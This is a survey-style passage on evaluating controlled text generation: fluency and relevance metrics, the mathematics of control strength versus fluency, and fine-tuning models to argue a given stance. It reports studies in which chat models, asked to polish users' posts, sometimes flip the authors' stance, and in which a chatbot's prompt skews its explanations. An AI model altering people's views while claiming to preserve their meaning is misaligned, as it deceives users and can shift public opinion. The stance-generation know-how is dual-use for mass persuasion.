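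Researchers have not settled on one scorer. *Controlled Text Generation for Large Language Model with Dynamic Attribute Graphs* (2024), which deals with toxicity and sentiment, uses GPT-2 Large, as do Wang and colleagues for StanceGen2024. *Bridging the Gap Between Training and Inference of Bayesian Controllable Language Models* (2022) generated its texts with GPT-2 Large, so for fairness it scored them with the bigger GPT-2 XL. A model tends to give high probabilities to text it generated, and a separate scorer reduces this advantage. GPT-2 XL is only partly separate, though, because it comes from the same family.

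Veličković and colleagues warn that the scorer with the lowest perplexity on human text may not be the most accurate one. Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. One is right 80% of the time and always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.8, so its perplexity is 1.65. The other is right 90% of the time but always gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.999. Its perplexity is higher, at 2.00, because when it is wrong it has given the right answer a probability of only 0.001.

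In an experiment with strings of digits, lower perplexity was closely associated with higher accuracy on strings of the length used in training (a correlation of −0.94). On much longer strings the correlation was positive, so versions of the model with higher perplexity tended to be more accurate. Similarly, a model that predicts encyclopaedia articles well may not score arguments on social media reliably.

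**Text length** affects perplexity because the first few tokens of a text are hard to predict with little context before them. Most of the Wikipedia passages shorter than 25 tokens had perplexities between 100 and 1,000, and scores became fairly stable only above about 100 tokens. In one example from Wang, Deng and colleagues, a sentence about the emperor Nero's rulings had a perplexity of 77.3, and the next sentence, about his obsession with popularity, had a perplexity of 187.9. Scored together, the two sentences had a perplexity of 60.6, lower than either alone. Judging from the token counts, the second sentence's perplexity must have fallen to about 40 when it followed the first.

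Replies on social media are usually short, so their fluency scores depend heavily on whether the scorer is also given the post. The levy reply that begins "I'm voting yes. The 14 is half empty" is more predictable after the resident's complaint about the number 14 than on its own. If a researcher scores replies without their posts, a method that writes longer replies will tend to appear more fluent.

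**Register**, the style of language that suits a situation, also affects the score. *Mixture-of-Skills* (2024) found that mathematical text had a lower perplexity than ordinary language under three different models. Informal writing can raise perplexity. People often leave out the final full stop online, and in Wang and Deng's tests, removing only that mark from Wikipedia passages raised their average perplexity from 169 to 280. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so it may also assign low probability to the names and slogans of the 2024 campaign, even in a natural comment. The high perplexity of the best stance-controlled model on StanceGen2024 may partly reflect a style learned from real comments.

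Fixed thresholds are risky for the same reasons. *Bridging the Gap* counts a text as excellent if its perplexity is below 40 and a classifier gives it a probability above 90% of having the requested attribute. Many well-written short sentences from Wikipedia would fail this test.

### Attempts to repair the score

One proposed correction allows for rare words. The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, compares the probability of a text with the probability its words would have if each appeared without context:

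SLOR = (1/n) × (log p(text) − log u(text))

Here u(text) is the product of the tokens' overall frequencies, and higher scores are better. If "levy" has a probability of 0.05 after "I'm voting for the" and an overall frequency of 0.00001, it adds log 5,000, or about 8.5, to the sum. A word whose probability in that position and overall frequency are both 0.05 adds nothing, although the two words would affect perplexity equally.

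Lorandi and Belz scored outputs from several control systems with both perplexity and SLOR. For sentiment control, the two measures agreed almost perfectly on the specialised systems, with a correlation of −0.98 (lower perplexity and higher SLOR are both better, so −1 is full agreement). Adding two prompted chat models, Falcon 40B and Llama 2 70B, changed the correlation to −0.07. The chat models' average perplexities were 3,119 and 764, compared with 17 to 129 for the specialised systems, but their SLOR scores fell within the specialised systems' range.

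Lorandi and Belz take this as evidence that SLOR corrects a bias against unusual but fluent text. That is plausible, but they had no human ratings to confirm it. SLOR also does not guard against loops, because repetition raises p(text) faster than it raises u(text). In their tests of topic control, CTRL, an early system, had the best score on both measures, although only 4% of the two-word sequences in its output were distinct, compared with 31–62% for the other systems.

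A more direct approach is to measure repetition with the distinct-word ratio, which linguists call the type-token ratio. It is the number of different words in a text divided by the total number of words. The repetitive levy reply and the successful one both have 33 words. The repetitive reply uses 14 different words, a ratio of 0.42, and the successful one uses 32, a ratio of 0.97.

The ratio does not measure word order or relevance. The successful reply would still score 0.97 with its words in reverse order, and the off-topic reply about the choir still scores 0.85. The ratio also falls as texts get longer, because words like "the" recur, so researchers should compare texts of similar length.

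*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines the two kinds of measure into one score. It squares the share of two-word sequences that are distinct and divides the result by the logarithm of perplexity. An ordinary text with a share of 0.98 and a perplexity of 20 scores 0.32. A repetitive text with a share of 0.4 and a perplexity of 3 scores lower, as intended, at 0.15. But the logarithm approaches zero as perplexity approaches 1, so extremely repetitive text can score well. Text that repeats the same few words, with a share of 0.2 and a perplexity of 1.11, scores 0.38, which is better than the ordinary text. Reporting the two numbers separately avoids this problem.

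Some methods remove repetitive text before anyone scores it. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) generate several samples and discard those with too few distinct words and word sequences. This is a reasonable way to improve the output, but if stronger control produces more repetitive text and the filter removes it, the fluency scores will not reflect the problem. The results should therefore include the share of texts discarded.

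### Which measures agree with judged fluency?

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, compared these measures with direct judgements of fluency across a wide range of control methods. Their main task was to make a model write about a given concept, such as carrots, socks or golf. They used 60 concepts and 100 vague prompts, such as "Tell a story", and generated 1,000 texts of up to 100 tokens for each combination of concept, method and model.

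The researchers tested three sizes of Qwen3 (0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and SmolLM3 (3 billion). They tested each as a base model, which has learned only to continue text, and as an instruction-tuned model, which has been trained further to follow requests. They compared prompting, fine-tuning on 400 sentences about the concept, and three forms of activation steering (ITI, CAA and Linear AcT).

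The judge, a 32-billion-parameter language model called OLMo 2, rated the texts from 0 to 2 on fluency, presence of the concept, and how well they followed the prompt. To check its ratings, the researchers rated 1,200 of the texts without knowing which method had produced them. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.78 for the concept, 0.62 for fluency and 0.46 for following the prompt. On fluency, the judge and the human rater gave the same score in about 85% of cases and opposite extremes in only 15 cases. The judge is usable for averages over many texts but less reliable for a single text.

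Macocco and colleagues then calculated how closely each automatic measure's ranking of the 48 combinations of model and method matched the ranking by judged fluency. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the exact reverse of the other. The correlation was 0 for perplexity, computed with a 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, and 0.81 for the distinct-word ratio.

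Some of their sample texts show how perplexity failed. The last column gives each text's similarity to the word "carrot", a measure explained below.

| Text | Perplexity | Similarity to "carrot" |
|---|---|---|
| "Carrots are carrot", repeated several times | 4.29 | 0.600 |
| Two plain sentences about carrots and vitamin A | 5.15 | 0.542 |
| A sentence about London's finances and population | 14.41 | −0.001 |
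| The opening of a fairy tale about a rabbit | 17.47 | 0.224 |
| "What is the sound of the carrot?" | 50.31 | 0.699 |

The loop has the lowest perplexity, and an odd but grammatical question has the highest. Fine-tuned models also tended to write ornate prose with high perplexity. When asked to describe a sound, one wrote "Softly rustling fabric, like the whisper of a sock sliding across a drawer".

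The 0.81 comes from averages for whole combinations, so it does not show that the ratio can pick out the more fluent of two replies. A measure of repetition was also bound to do well, because repetition was the main fault of the steered texts and the judge's instructions gave it as an example of poor fluency. Macocco and colleagues doubt that the ratio would be sensitive enough to detect the subtler faults of better methods. The result for perplexity is more worrying, since studies of steering have relied on perplexity to check that text stays fluent.

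In the same study, steering base models could add the concept, but it made the texts less fluent and less faithful to the prompt, often because they repeated the concept's name. CAA balanced these effects best of the three steering methods. Steered instruction-tuned models still wrote fluently, but their texts were hardly more likely to mention the concept than unsteered texts. Steering was also less effective on larger models. Prompting and fine-tuning were both better than steering at adding a concept while keeping the text fluent.

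The order changed when the task was to remove toxicity. The researchers gave the models prompts designed to provoke toxic text, and all three steering methods were more effective at preventing it than prompting or fine-tuning. For the prompting method, they used fairly simple instructions, such as a request to complete the text politely, and they note that more elaborate ones might have done better.

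The study did not test stance. A model can write about carrots just by naming them, but text that names the levy in every sentence can still oppose it. Taking a side may also combine both tasks, since the model has to add support and leave out hedges it would otherwise include. The study is good evidence of how fluency measures behave when control produces loops, but weaker evidence of which method would best control stance, particularly in models much larger than 14 billion parameters.

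### Relevance as similarity

To score relevance, researchers usually turn texts into embeddings, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with related meanings have similar lists. They then compare two lists, u and v, by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products when the two lists are multiplied number by number, and dividing by the bottom adjusts for their lengths as vectors. For the short lists (1, 2) and (2, 1), the similarity is 4/5, or 0.8, though real embeddings have hundreds of numbers. Identical texts score 1 and unrelated ones usually score near 0, as the sentence about London does in the table.

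Relevance scores are not percentages, and a small difference in score can accompany a large change in the text. In the toxicity tests of *Controlled Text Generation for Large Language Model with Dynamic Attribute Graphs*, a decoding-time method called FUDGE raised average perplexity on the most toxic prompts from 33 to 368, while average similarity between prompt and continuation fell only from 0.44 to 0.36.

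That paper compares each text with its prompt, which is always available, but a text can score well by repeating the prompt. In Macocco's study, a dictionary-style definition of sound had a similarity of 0.66 to the prompt "Describe a sound", while the opening of an actual story scored only 0.33 against "Narrate a journey". Refusals often scored highly too, because they restated the request.

In the levy example, "So the 14 is half empty and you don't want to pay sixty dollars" would be very similar to the resident's post. The successful reply's remark about the cost of parking would probably lower its similarity, even though it helps make the reply a good answer. An LLM judge can also overrate text that stays close to the prompt's wording. In 176 cases, Macocco and colleagues gave a text 1 out of 2 for following the prompt and their judge gave it 2. Most of these texts merely elaborated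 on the wording of the prompt, for example by defining "belief" when the task was to explain one.

Wang and colleagues instead compare generated comments with comments that people wrote. This gives credit for the kinds of points people make in reply to a post, even if the post never mentions them, but the score also depends on who happened to comment. In StanceGen2024, for example, 87% of the comments under Kamala Harris's posts opposed her and 13% supported her.

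Suppose a generated comment has an average similarity of 0.6 to real comments on its own side and 0.5 to those on the other side. Under a typical Harris post, about 87% of comments are opposing and 13% are supportive. Compared with all of them, an opposing comment would score 0.87 × 0.6 + 0.13 × 0.5, or about 0.59, while an equally good supportive comment would score 0.13 × 0.6 + 0.87 × 0.5, or about 0.51. This gap of more than 0.07 is larger than the spread of about 0.05 in relevance between the systems that Wang and colleagues tested. A method could therefore raise its relevance score by ignoring requests for support and always writing opposing comments.

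The size of the penalty depends on how strongly the embeddings reflect stance. *TATA* (2023), a system for detecting stance, uses special training to place texts with the same stance close together and texts with different stances further apart. The need for such training suggests that ordinary embeddings mostly capture topic. If so, the penalty will be smaller than in this example.

Comparing each generated comment only with real comments that take the requested stance would remove the imbalance, but it would leave few comparisons for the less common stance. StanceGen2024 has about two supportive comments and more than twelve opposing ones per Harris post, so the supportive scores would be noisier. Researchers could report scores for each stance separately, with the number of real comments used to calculate them.

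### What to report together

A sound evaluation would start with people rating a sample of replies for fluency and relevance while viewing the original post. The sample should cover each method and each level of control strength. An LLM judge can then rate the rest, if the researchers publish how closely its ratings match the human ones. In the rating instructions, the researchers should define a relevant reply as one that answers the post rather than merely restating it.

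Perplexity is still useful alongside these ratings if the same model also scores human replies of similar length to the same posts. A much higher or lower perplexity for the generated replies than for the human ones would be a reason to read the texts. The distinct-word ratio shows whether a low perplexity comes from repetition.

Variety between replies needs a separate measure, because a model could produce the same excellent comment about the levy a thousand times and every copy would pass a fluency test. Macocco and colleagues measured the average similarity between texts on the same concept and found that it rose as control became more successful. Some similarity is inevitable when all the texts are about one concept, such as carrots, but similarity would be a drawback in a mass letter-writing campaign.

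Researchers should also report how many replies meet every requirement at once. If 90% of replies take the requested stance, 90% are fluent and 90% are relevant, anywhere from 70% to 90% could meet all three requirements. When Lorandi and Belz asked systems to control sentiment and topic together, one system got the sentiment right in 85.5% of texts and the topic right in 64.9%, an average of 75.2%, but got both right in only 53.9%.

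## Why stronger control can cost fluency, and when it need not

Researchers generally expect stronger control to make text less fluent. *Guidance Is Not a Hyperparameter* (2026), which deals with models that refine a whole text in several passes, describes balancing control and fluency as a "fundamental challenge". In *Prompt Compression and Contrastive Conditioning for Controllability and Toxicity Reduction*, Wingate, Shoeybi and Sorensen (2022) say this happens because the model "must sacrifice its original objective (perplexity) for the steering objective". In their experiments on GPT-2 models, stronger control generally made the text less toxic but raised its perplexity.

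The argument depends on four premises:

1. The base model's uncontrolled text is as fluent as the model can produce.
2. Stronger control moves the output further from the base distribution.
3. As the output moves away, it becomes less probable under the base model, so its perplexity rises.
4. Less probable text is less fluent.

If all four held, every gain in control would reduce fluency. A short derivation confirms that control moves the output away from the base distribution, but also shows that the text can become more probable in the process. Whether probable text is also fluent depends on how well the base model writes, which cannot be derived mathematically.

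### Reweighting the base distribution

Let p(x) be the probability that the base model gives to a whole reply x. Let a(x) be an attribute score between 0 and 1, such as a classifier's estimate of the probability that x supports the levy. A simple way to exert control is to multiply each reply's probability by its score, raised to the power of the control strength α:

q(x) = p(x) × a(x)^α / Z

Z is the sum of p(x) × a(x)^α over all replies, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. When α is 0, q is the base distribution. When α is 1 and the scores are accurate, q is the distribution of the base model's replies given that they support the levy. A larger α favours the highest-scoring replies even more strongly. Wingate and colleagues apply the same formula to each next token instead of to whole replies.

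In logarithms, the formula becomes

log q(x) = log p(x) + α log a(x) − log Z

Write E for an average over replies drawn from q. The derivative of log Z with respect to α is E[log a], so log q(x) changes at the rate log a(x) − E[log a]. Replies with above-average log scores become more probable and the others less so. It follows that the average of any property f(x) that does not itself depend on α changes at the rate

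E[f × log a] − E[f] × E[log a] = Cov(f, log a)

The right-hand side is the covariance of f and log a. It is positive if replies with high scores tend to have high values of f, and negative if they tend to have low ones.

**Control.** When f is log a, its covariance with log a is the variance of log a, so the mean log score rises with α at a rate equal to that variance. A variance is never negative, so a larger α never reduces control by this measure. It also never reduces the share of replies that score above any fixed cutoff.

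The KL divergence of q from p is the average of log q(x) − log p(x) over replies drawn from q, which equals α E[log a] − log Z. As α increases, the divergence grows at a rate of α times the variance of log a over those replies. Control therefore makes q differ from p unless all the replies that the model might write have the same score, in which case control has no effect.

Setting f to log p, the log probability under the base model, gives Cov(log p, log a), which can be positive or negative. Stronger control lowers the mean log probability and raises perplexity if supportive replies tend to be less probable than others, and does the opposite if they tend to be more probable.

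### A worked example

Suppose the base model has only four possible replies to the resident who complained about the half-empty bus.

| Reply | Base probability | Support score | Probability at α = 1 | Probability at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.003 |
| Mild support | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Strong support | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Slogan | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

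For the neutral reply at α = 1, the weight is 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06. The four weights add up to 0.3745, so the reply's normalized weight is 0.06 / 0.3745 ≈ 0.16. The next table gives the averages. A reply's surprise is −log p(x), and the exponential of the mean surprise is the base model's perplexity when each reply is treated as a single token.

| α | Mean support score | KL divergence from base | Exponential of mean surprise |
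|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.37 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 5.4 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 8.0 |

Here the trade-off matches the argument's prediction, and it also gets worse as control gets stronger. Going from α = 0 to α = 1 raises mean support by 0.32, while going from 1 to 3 adds only 0.15 and more than doubles the KL divergence. The trade-off worsens because the rate for departure divided by the rate for control is α, so each further unit of mean log score adds α units of KL divergence.

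Now suppose someone wants replies that do not support the levy, and a classifier scores the same four replies 0.9, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.01. At α = 1, the mean score rises from 0.63 to 0.81 and the KL divergence from 0 to 0.19, while the exponential of mean surprise falls from 2.8 to 1.9. The output has moved away from the base distribution but become more probable under it, because the highest-scoring reply is the one the base model was already most likely to write.

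The two measures can move in opposite directions because mean surprise is the sum of the KL divergence and the entropy of q, which measures how varied the output is. When the request is for non-supportive replies, entropy falls from 1.03 to 0.45, much more than the KL divergence rises, so mean surprise falls.

Stronger steering reduces fluency in some models but not others. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) compares the perplexity of emotional text at two steering strengths, one ten times the other. For one Gemma 2 model, perplexity at the stronger setting was 0.9 times that at the weaker one, and the text stayed coherent. A Gemma 3 model also had low perplexity at high strength, but only because it repeated itself. Llama 3.2 reached a perplexity of 1,870, and Qwen2.5 passed 2,400 as Chinese tokens appeared in its output.

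### A theorem about a different text

A recent theorem seems to rule out control without some loss of performance. In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) conclude that "steering necessarily degrades global performance". They analysed a simplified model in which activation steering has the same effect as reweighting each next-token probability. They proved that, for small steering strength α, the model's cross-entropy (the logarithm of its perplexity) rises by about α²/2 times the variance of the log scores.

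The result concerns ordinary text, though, not the steered model's own output. To check it, the researchers steered real models towards traits such as joy and evil and had them predict a million tokens of web text. Cross-entropy was lowest without steering, rose on both sides of zero, and levelled off at high strengths. Cross-entropy on ordinary text is a sound measure of departure from the base model but a poor measure of bad writing, because a model that has to support the levy should become worse at predicting comments from the levy's opponents.

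For small α, the KL divergence in the derivation is also about α²/2 times the variance, while the mean log score grows by α times the variance. Weak control therefore causes very little departure. In the levy example, the variance at α = 0 is about 1.02, so an α of 0.1 raises the mean log score by about 0.10 and the KL divergence by only 0.005.

### Unavoidable and avoidable cost

*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) proves that, among all distributions with a given KL divergence from the base model, only the reweighted one has the highest mean log score. No other method can therefore achieve the same control with less departure from the base model.

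The proof takes a few lines. Let r be the distribution that some other method produces. Substituting the formula for q into the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(r‖p) − KL(q‖p) = KL(r‖q) + α × (mean log a under r − mean log a under q)

If r departs from the base no more than q does, the left side is zero or negative. KL(r‖q) is positive unless r and q are identical, so the mean log score must be lower under r. If instead r achieves exactly the same mean log score as q, the last term vanishes and

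KL(r‖p) = KL(q‖p) + KL(r‖q)

*A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) uses a more general version of this equation, the Pythagorean identity. It divides a method's departure from the base into KL(q‖p), which is unavoidable at that level of control, and KL(r‖q), the avoidable part that the method adds.

A method that adjusts one word at a time can easily depart from the base model more than it needs to. Suppose half of the base model's replies open with "The buses" and half with "The cost". Nine in ten of the first group go on to support the levy, compared with one in ten of the second. Half of all replies then support the levy, and the smallest departure that makes every reply supportive is log 2, or about 0.69. That minimum requires nine replies in ten to open with "The buses".

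A method that ignores where each opening leads would still use each opening half the time, then force support afterwards. Its KL divergence from the base model is 1.20, of which 0.51 is avoidable. Half of its replies begin with "The cost" and then turn to support, which the base model would do only one time in ten after that opening. A reader might notice an awkward join at that point.

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) works out the exact correction for models in which each token depends on a limited number of earlier ones. Besides its own score, each possible next token needs a look-ahead factor, which is the combined weight of all the continuations that could follow it. A long reply has too many possible continuations to add up, so practical methods that adjust word probabilities must approximate this factor or leave it out.

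Another option is to generate n complete replies and keep the one with the highest score. This best-of-n method needs no look-ahead because it scores finished text. Its KL divergence from the base is at most log n. In the levy example, the best of three replies has a mean support score of 0.66 and a KL divergence of 0.33. Its mean log score is −0.67, and the highest possible at that KL divergence is −0.66. Yang and colleagues compared best-of-n with the optimal distribution on randomly chosen distributions with more than 1,000 possible outputs. The KL divergence between the two was at most 0.01 for every n up to 1,000.

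Best-of-n needs more computation instead. A KL divergence of 0.1 per token adds up to 4 over a 40-token reply. Under Yang and colleagues' result for long texts, best-of-n would then need e⁴, or about 55, candidates per reply. For a 200-token reply, it would need nearly 500 million.

Experiments on attributes other than stance suggest that much of the fluency loss in published results is avoidable. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) tested several ways of making GPT-2 less toxic. Without control, GPT-2 wrote at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 52% of prompts, and its text had an average perplexity of 25.45. GeDi, an existing method, reduced that share to 21.7% but raised perplexity to 60.03. The paper's own method, also called DExperts, reduced it to 12.8% with a perplexity of 32.41. Since DExperts reduced toxicity more and raised perplexity less, most of GeDi's increase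 in perplexity cannot have been necessary to reduce toxicity.

The trade-off between control and fluency that Wingate and colleagues describe as expected also came partly from how they built their score. They scored each candidate token by comparing its probability after a set of polite examples with its probability after a set of toxic ones. When they compressed each set into a few learned vectors, they generally got less toxic text at the same perplexity.

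*Air-Decoding* (2023) calls a loss of fluency at high control strength "Attribute Collapse", and reduces it by reconstructing the probabilities used for control. The reconstruction kept fluency from deteriorating as control strength rose, and accuracy on the attribute was high with or without it. In *What Can We Actually Steer?*, which covers behaviours such as personality traits and the imitation of public figures, coherence averaged 49.3 under activation steering and about 88 under prompting. Steering was also worse than prompting at imitating public figures, so greater control cannot explain the whole gap in coherence.

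### Is the base model a good standard?

All the measures so far define loss of fluency as distance from the base model or improbability under it. Khalifa and colleagues explain that the base model became "the yardstick for fluency" because open-ended writing has no correct answer to compare a text with. Researchers had also seen models lose coherence when training moved them too far from the base model.

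But a base model's probabilities reflect how common a text is, and common writing can be bad. A comment full of clichés may be more probable than a well-made, original argument. Holtzman's team found that human writing is unpredictable, so lower probability can even bring a text closer to it.

The general rule from the derivation applies to any measure of fluency, including human ratings. If f(x) is a reader's rating of a reply, the average rating changes at the rate Cov(f, log a), whatever the base model's probabilities are. Suppose readers rate the fluency of the four levy replies at 0.7 for the neutral one, which they find a little stilted, 0.9 for the mild and strong ones, and 0.5 for the slogan. The average rating is 0.76 without control, 0.82 at α = 1, 0.81 at α = 3 and 0.69 at α = 10. Moderate control therefore improves the writing in this example, although perplexity (the exponential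 of mean surprise) suggests a steady decline, rising from 2.8 to 13.3 over the same range.

Liu and colleagues found that DExperts raised GPT-2's perplexity by about a quarter, but people who compared pairs of continuations for 120 prompts rated those with and without it equally fluent. The study controlled toxicity, not stance, and the continuations were at most 20 tokens long, so the result does not rule out a loss of fluency in longer arguments.

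The choice of base distribution also matters. Asking an instruction-tuned model to support the levy changes its probabilities before any other control begins. The prompted model's output may be far from the unprompted model's, but that distance is not a sign of bad writing. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) avoids this problem when measuring text steered towards honesty or compassion. It prompts the unsteered model for aligned behaviour, computes the mean surprise of the steered text under that model, and compares it with the surprise of the model's own answers to the same prompt. An equivalent test for stance would compare steered supportive replies with the same model's replies when simply asked for support.

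Perplexity under the base model is still useful for detecting collapse, because unusual but well-written text is unlikely to score as high as 1,870. For differences as small as those between DExperts and plain GPT-2, human readers judge fluency more reliably.

### Why one side can cost more than the other

Models often lean towards one side without being asked, and this affects how far they must depart from their usual output to meet a request. Suppose a yes-or-no score accepts every reply on the requested side and rejects the rest. Khalifa and colleagues show that the model then departs least if it keeps the accepted replies in their original proportions. If the base model takes the requested side in a share s of its replies, the KL divergence is log(1/s). In the levy example, 40% of replies are supportive, so making them all supportive requires a divergence of 0.92, while making them all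 neutral requires only 0.51.

These figures apply to the whole reply. For a 40-token reply, 0.92 is 0.023 per token, which would raise perplexity by about 2% if supportive replies were as varied as the original mixture. Even if the base model took the requested side only once in a hundred replies, the increase would be about 12%. The worked example makes the effect look much larger because it treats each reply as a single token. If perplexity doubles in an experiment, the base model's low rate of taking the requested side is unlikely to be the main reason. The method has probably damaged the writing or pushed for extreme replies, as a high α does with the slogan.

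*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* provides evidence of such leans on 13 contested topics. The researchers asked nine models from the Llama, GPT, Gemma, Ministral and Qwen families to improve human-written tweets and turn human-written arguments into posts, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Eight of the models were open-weight, and the ninth was OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. For each text, the researchers worded the request three ways and collected five responses to each wording.

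Five classifiers together scored every text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The researchers used only original texts whose stance the classifiers had identified correctly, up to 200 on each side of a topic. They counted how often a rewritten text scored on the opposite side of 0.5 from its original.

| Model | Topic | In favour became against | Against became in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | Acknowledging climate change | 0.64% | 14.87% |
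| gpt-5.6-luna | Feminism | 0.92% | 18.80% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | Hillary Clinton | 0.54% | 2.32% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | Death penalty | 11.15% | 1.58% |
| gemma-3-12b-it | Acknowledging climate change | 6.41% | 56.67% |
| gemma-3-12b-it | Atheism | 19.26% | 1.29% |

The formula log(1/s) converts these rates into the departure needed for every rewrite to keep its author's stance. For gpt-5.6-luna on climate change, it is at least 0.16 for authors who reject the claim and about 0.006 for those who accept it. For the small Gemma model, it is 0.84 and 0.07. With Gemma, an author who rejects the claim would need 2.3 drafts on average to get one that kept their stance, and an author who accepts it would need about 1.1. The departures are small when spread over a whole post, although the ratios between the two groups are large.

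Some of the changes may come from models misreading tweets rather than favoring one side. One tweet mocked alarm about melting ice and ended with a hashtag calling climate change a hoax. A Ministral model turned it into a sincere warning about the Arctic. If people who reject climate science are more often sarcastic about it, misread sarcasm alone would produce unequal rates for the two sides. The collection also has few tweets from people who reject climate science, so the climate figures are less certain than those for feminism.

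Two other findings suggest that the models' own leanings play a part. When the researchers put a political viewpoint in Gemma's instructions, its shifts moved in the expected direction. Across models and topics, the direction of a model's shifts also correlated moderately (0.41) with the opinion it expressed when asked for a statement. Atheism was an exception, since the models' statements about it were favourable but they tended to shift posts against it. Asking a model for its opinion is therefore an unreliable way to predict which side will be harder to write for.

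The study ran simulations based on a Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom had Gemma edit their posts on abortion. The long-run change in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the average shift from a single round of editing, because each edited post influenced other users, whose posts Gemma then edited. The simulations assume that people average their neighbours' opinions with their own, so they show how a lean could grow but don't measure how much it grows in practice.

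The control method can also make fluency fall more in one direction than in the other. *Steering at the Source* (2026) reports that, for six personas, text lost coherence sooner when steered towards an extreme persona than towards neutral behaviour. This is consistent with a base model that seldom writes extreme text. In Liu and colleagues' sentiment experiments, however, GeDi had a perplexity of 58.41 when steering towards positive text and 84.11 towards negative text, while DExperts had nearly equal perplexities of 45.83 and 45.91. Both methods were steering GPT-2, so the model's own tendency towards one sentiment cannot alone explain GeDi's gap. DebaTune's scores also differ between arguing for and against a claim, and its training method may be partly responsible.

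A single line of a prompt can change which stance a model favors. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* also examined a feature on X that has the chatbot Grok explain posts. The researchers ran X's published prompt on 39 posts for abortion rights and 39 against. Grok's statements supported the post's stance more often when the post was against abortion rights, by an estimated 24 percentage points. The researchers then removed each of the prompt's four guidelines in turn. Without the one that invited Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer statistically significant.

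## Fine-tuning models to take a stance

Researchers who control stance, rather than toxicity, sentiment or topic, have often used fine-tuning. For each training text x, the model receives a control c that names the target and the side, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise log p(x | c). Perplexity depends on the same kind of log probability, so fine-tuning has no separate steering objective that competes with fluency. The model learns to imitate the examples' side, style and any faults. Well-written examples could therefore improve both control and fluency, while hedged or garbled ones could harm both. Fine-tuning also replaces the base distribution, so the unavoidable distance from the original model derived for reweighting is a poor guide to how well the retrained model writes.

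### Control codes

In *Aspect-Controlled Neural Argument Generation*, Schiller, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020) fine-tuned CTRL, a language model built to take a short label, or control code, before each text. Their codes give a topic, a stance and an aspect, the point on which the argument rests. "Nuclear Energy CON cancer" is the code for an argument against nuclear energy that concerns cancer. For the transport levy, a code might be "transport levy PRO parking".

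Schiller and colleagues needed far more labelled arguments than people could supply, so they had classifiers do most of the labelling. They searched a large web crawl and several years of Reddit comments for eight topics, including gun control and school uniforms, and split the results into sentences. A classification service called ArgumenText sorted the sentences into arguments for, arguments against and non-arguments. Another model, trained on 5,032 arguments that crowd workers had marked up, identified the aspects. They then grouped sentences with the same code and trained one model on the web text and another on the Reddit text, using up to 1.6 million sentences for each.

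Grouping the training sentences by aspect made the models much more likely to address the requested aspect, which appeared in 74% of the web model's arguments and 79% of the Reddit model's, compared with 8% for a model trained on ungrouped sentences. This control helps with relevance, because a writer can detect the aspects of an opponent's argument and request the opposite stance on each. When the researchers did this with a complaint about radioactive waste, one generated reply claimed that the radioactivity would be gone in about 300 years. The reply is fluent, takes the requested side and answers the complaint, but it leaves out the longer-lived parts of spent fuel.

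To measure control, the researchers ran ArgumenText on 7,991 generated sentences. It did not recognise 13.8% of the Reddit model's sentences and 15.6% of the web model's as arguments. F-scores for the requested side ranged from 0.78 to 0.83. However, the scoring is circular because ArgumenText had also labelled the training data. Its own F-score for telling the two sides apart was 0.77 against human labels, so the generator could have learned ArgumenText's mistakes and had them scored as correct.

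The study did not measure fluency. A model trained to predict argument quality gave the web model's output an average score of 0.76 out of 1 and human-written arguments an average of 0.75. However, its predictions correlated only moderately (0.52) with human ratings. One of the lowest-rated outputs, for the code "marijuana legalization PRO benefits", was "Decrease amount of police officers needed 6." The stray number looks like part of a numbered list on a web page. The web model would have learned to copy such numbers along with the arguments.

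Saha and Srihari (2023), in *ArgU*, trained a generator to combine given facts into an argument, using one code to control stance and another to control the pattern of reasoning, such as an appeal to authority. Two people rated the stance and fluency of 50 arguments from each of four versions. Arguments from the version with only the stance code took the requested side 84% of the time, compared with 65% for the version with only the reasoning code. The two versions had almost equal fluency ratings, at 4.95 and 4.98 out of 5.

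The stance code therefore improved control with almost no loss of fluency, although small differences could be missed when ratings are so close to the maximum. It may have weakened the logic, for which the stance-only version scored 3.98 and the reasoning-only version 4.17. With 50 arguments per version, neither the fluency gap nor the logic gap is strong evidence. Versions with both codes took the right side in 78% and 80% of cases, only two or three arguments fewer than the stance-only version.

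Some of ArgU's failures were fully readable. When asked for an argument in favour of abortion, it wrote that banning abortion was an important step towards reproductive rights. Saha and Srihari suspect that the model associates negation with the "con" side and makes mistakes when one of the facts is negative, as in "stop people from having abortions".

### Training on debates

Li and colleagues took more care over the training texts. They suspected that a chatbot asked once for a one-sided statement would produce a weak or hedged one, so for DebaTune they made it defend the statement first. Applied to the levy, the method would work as follows:

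1. GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, writes a one-sentence argument for one side, such as "The levy would make buses more frequent."
2. One copy of ChatGPT expands the argument into a full statement. A second copy, told to oppose it, looks for flaws and asks questions, perhaps about why the town should pay for a bus that is half empty.
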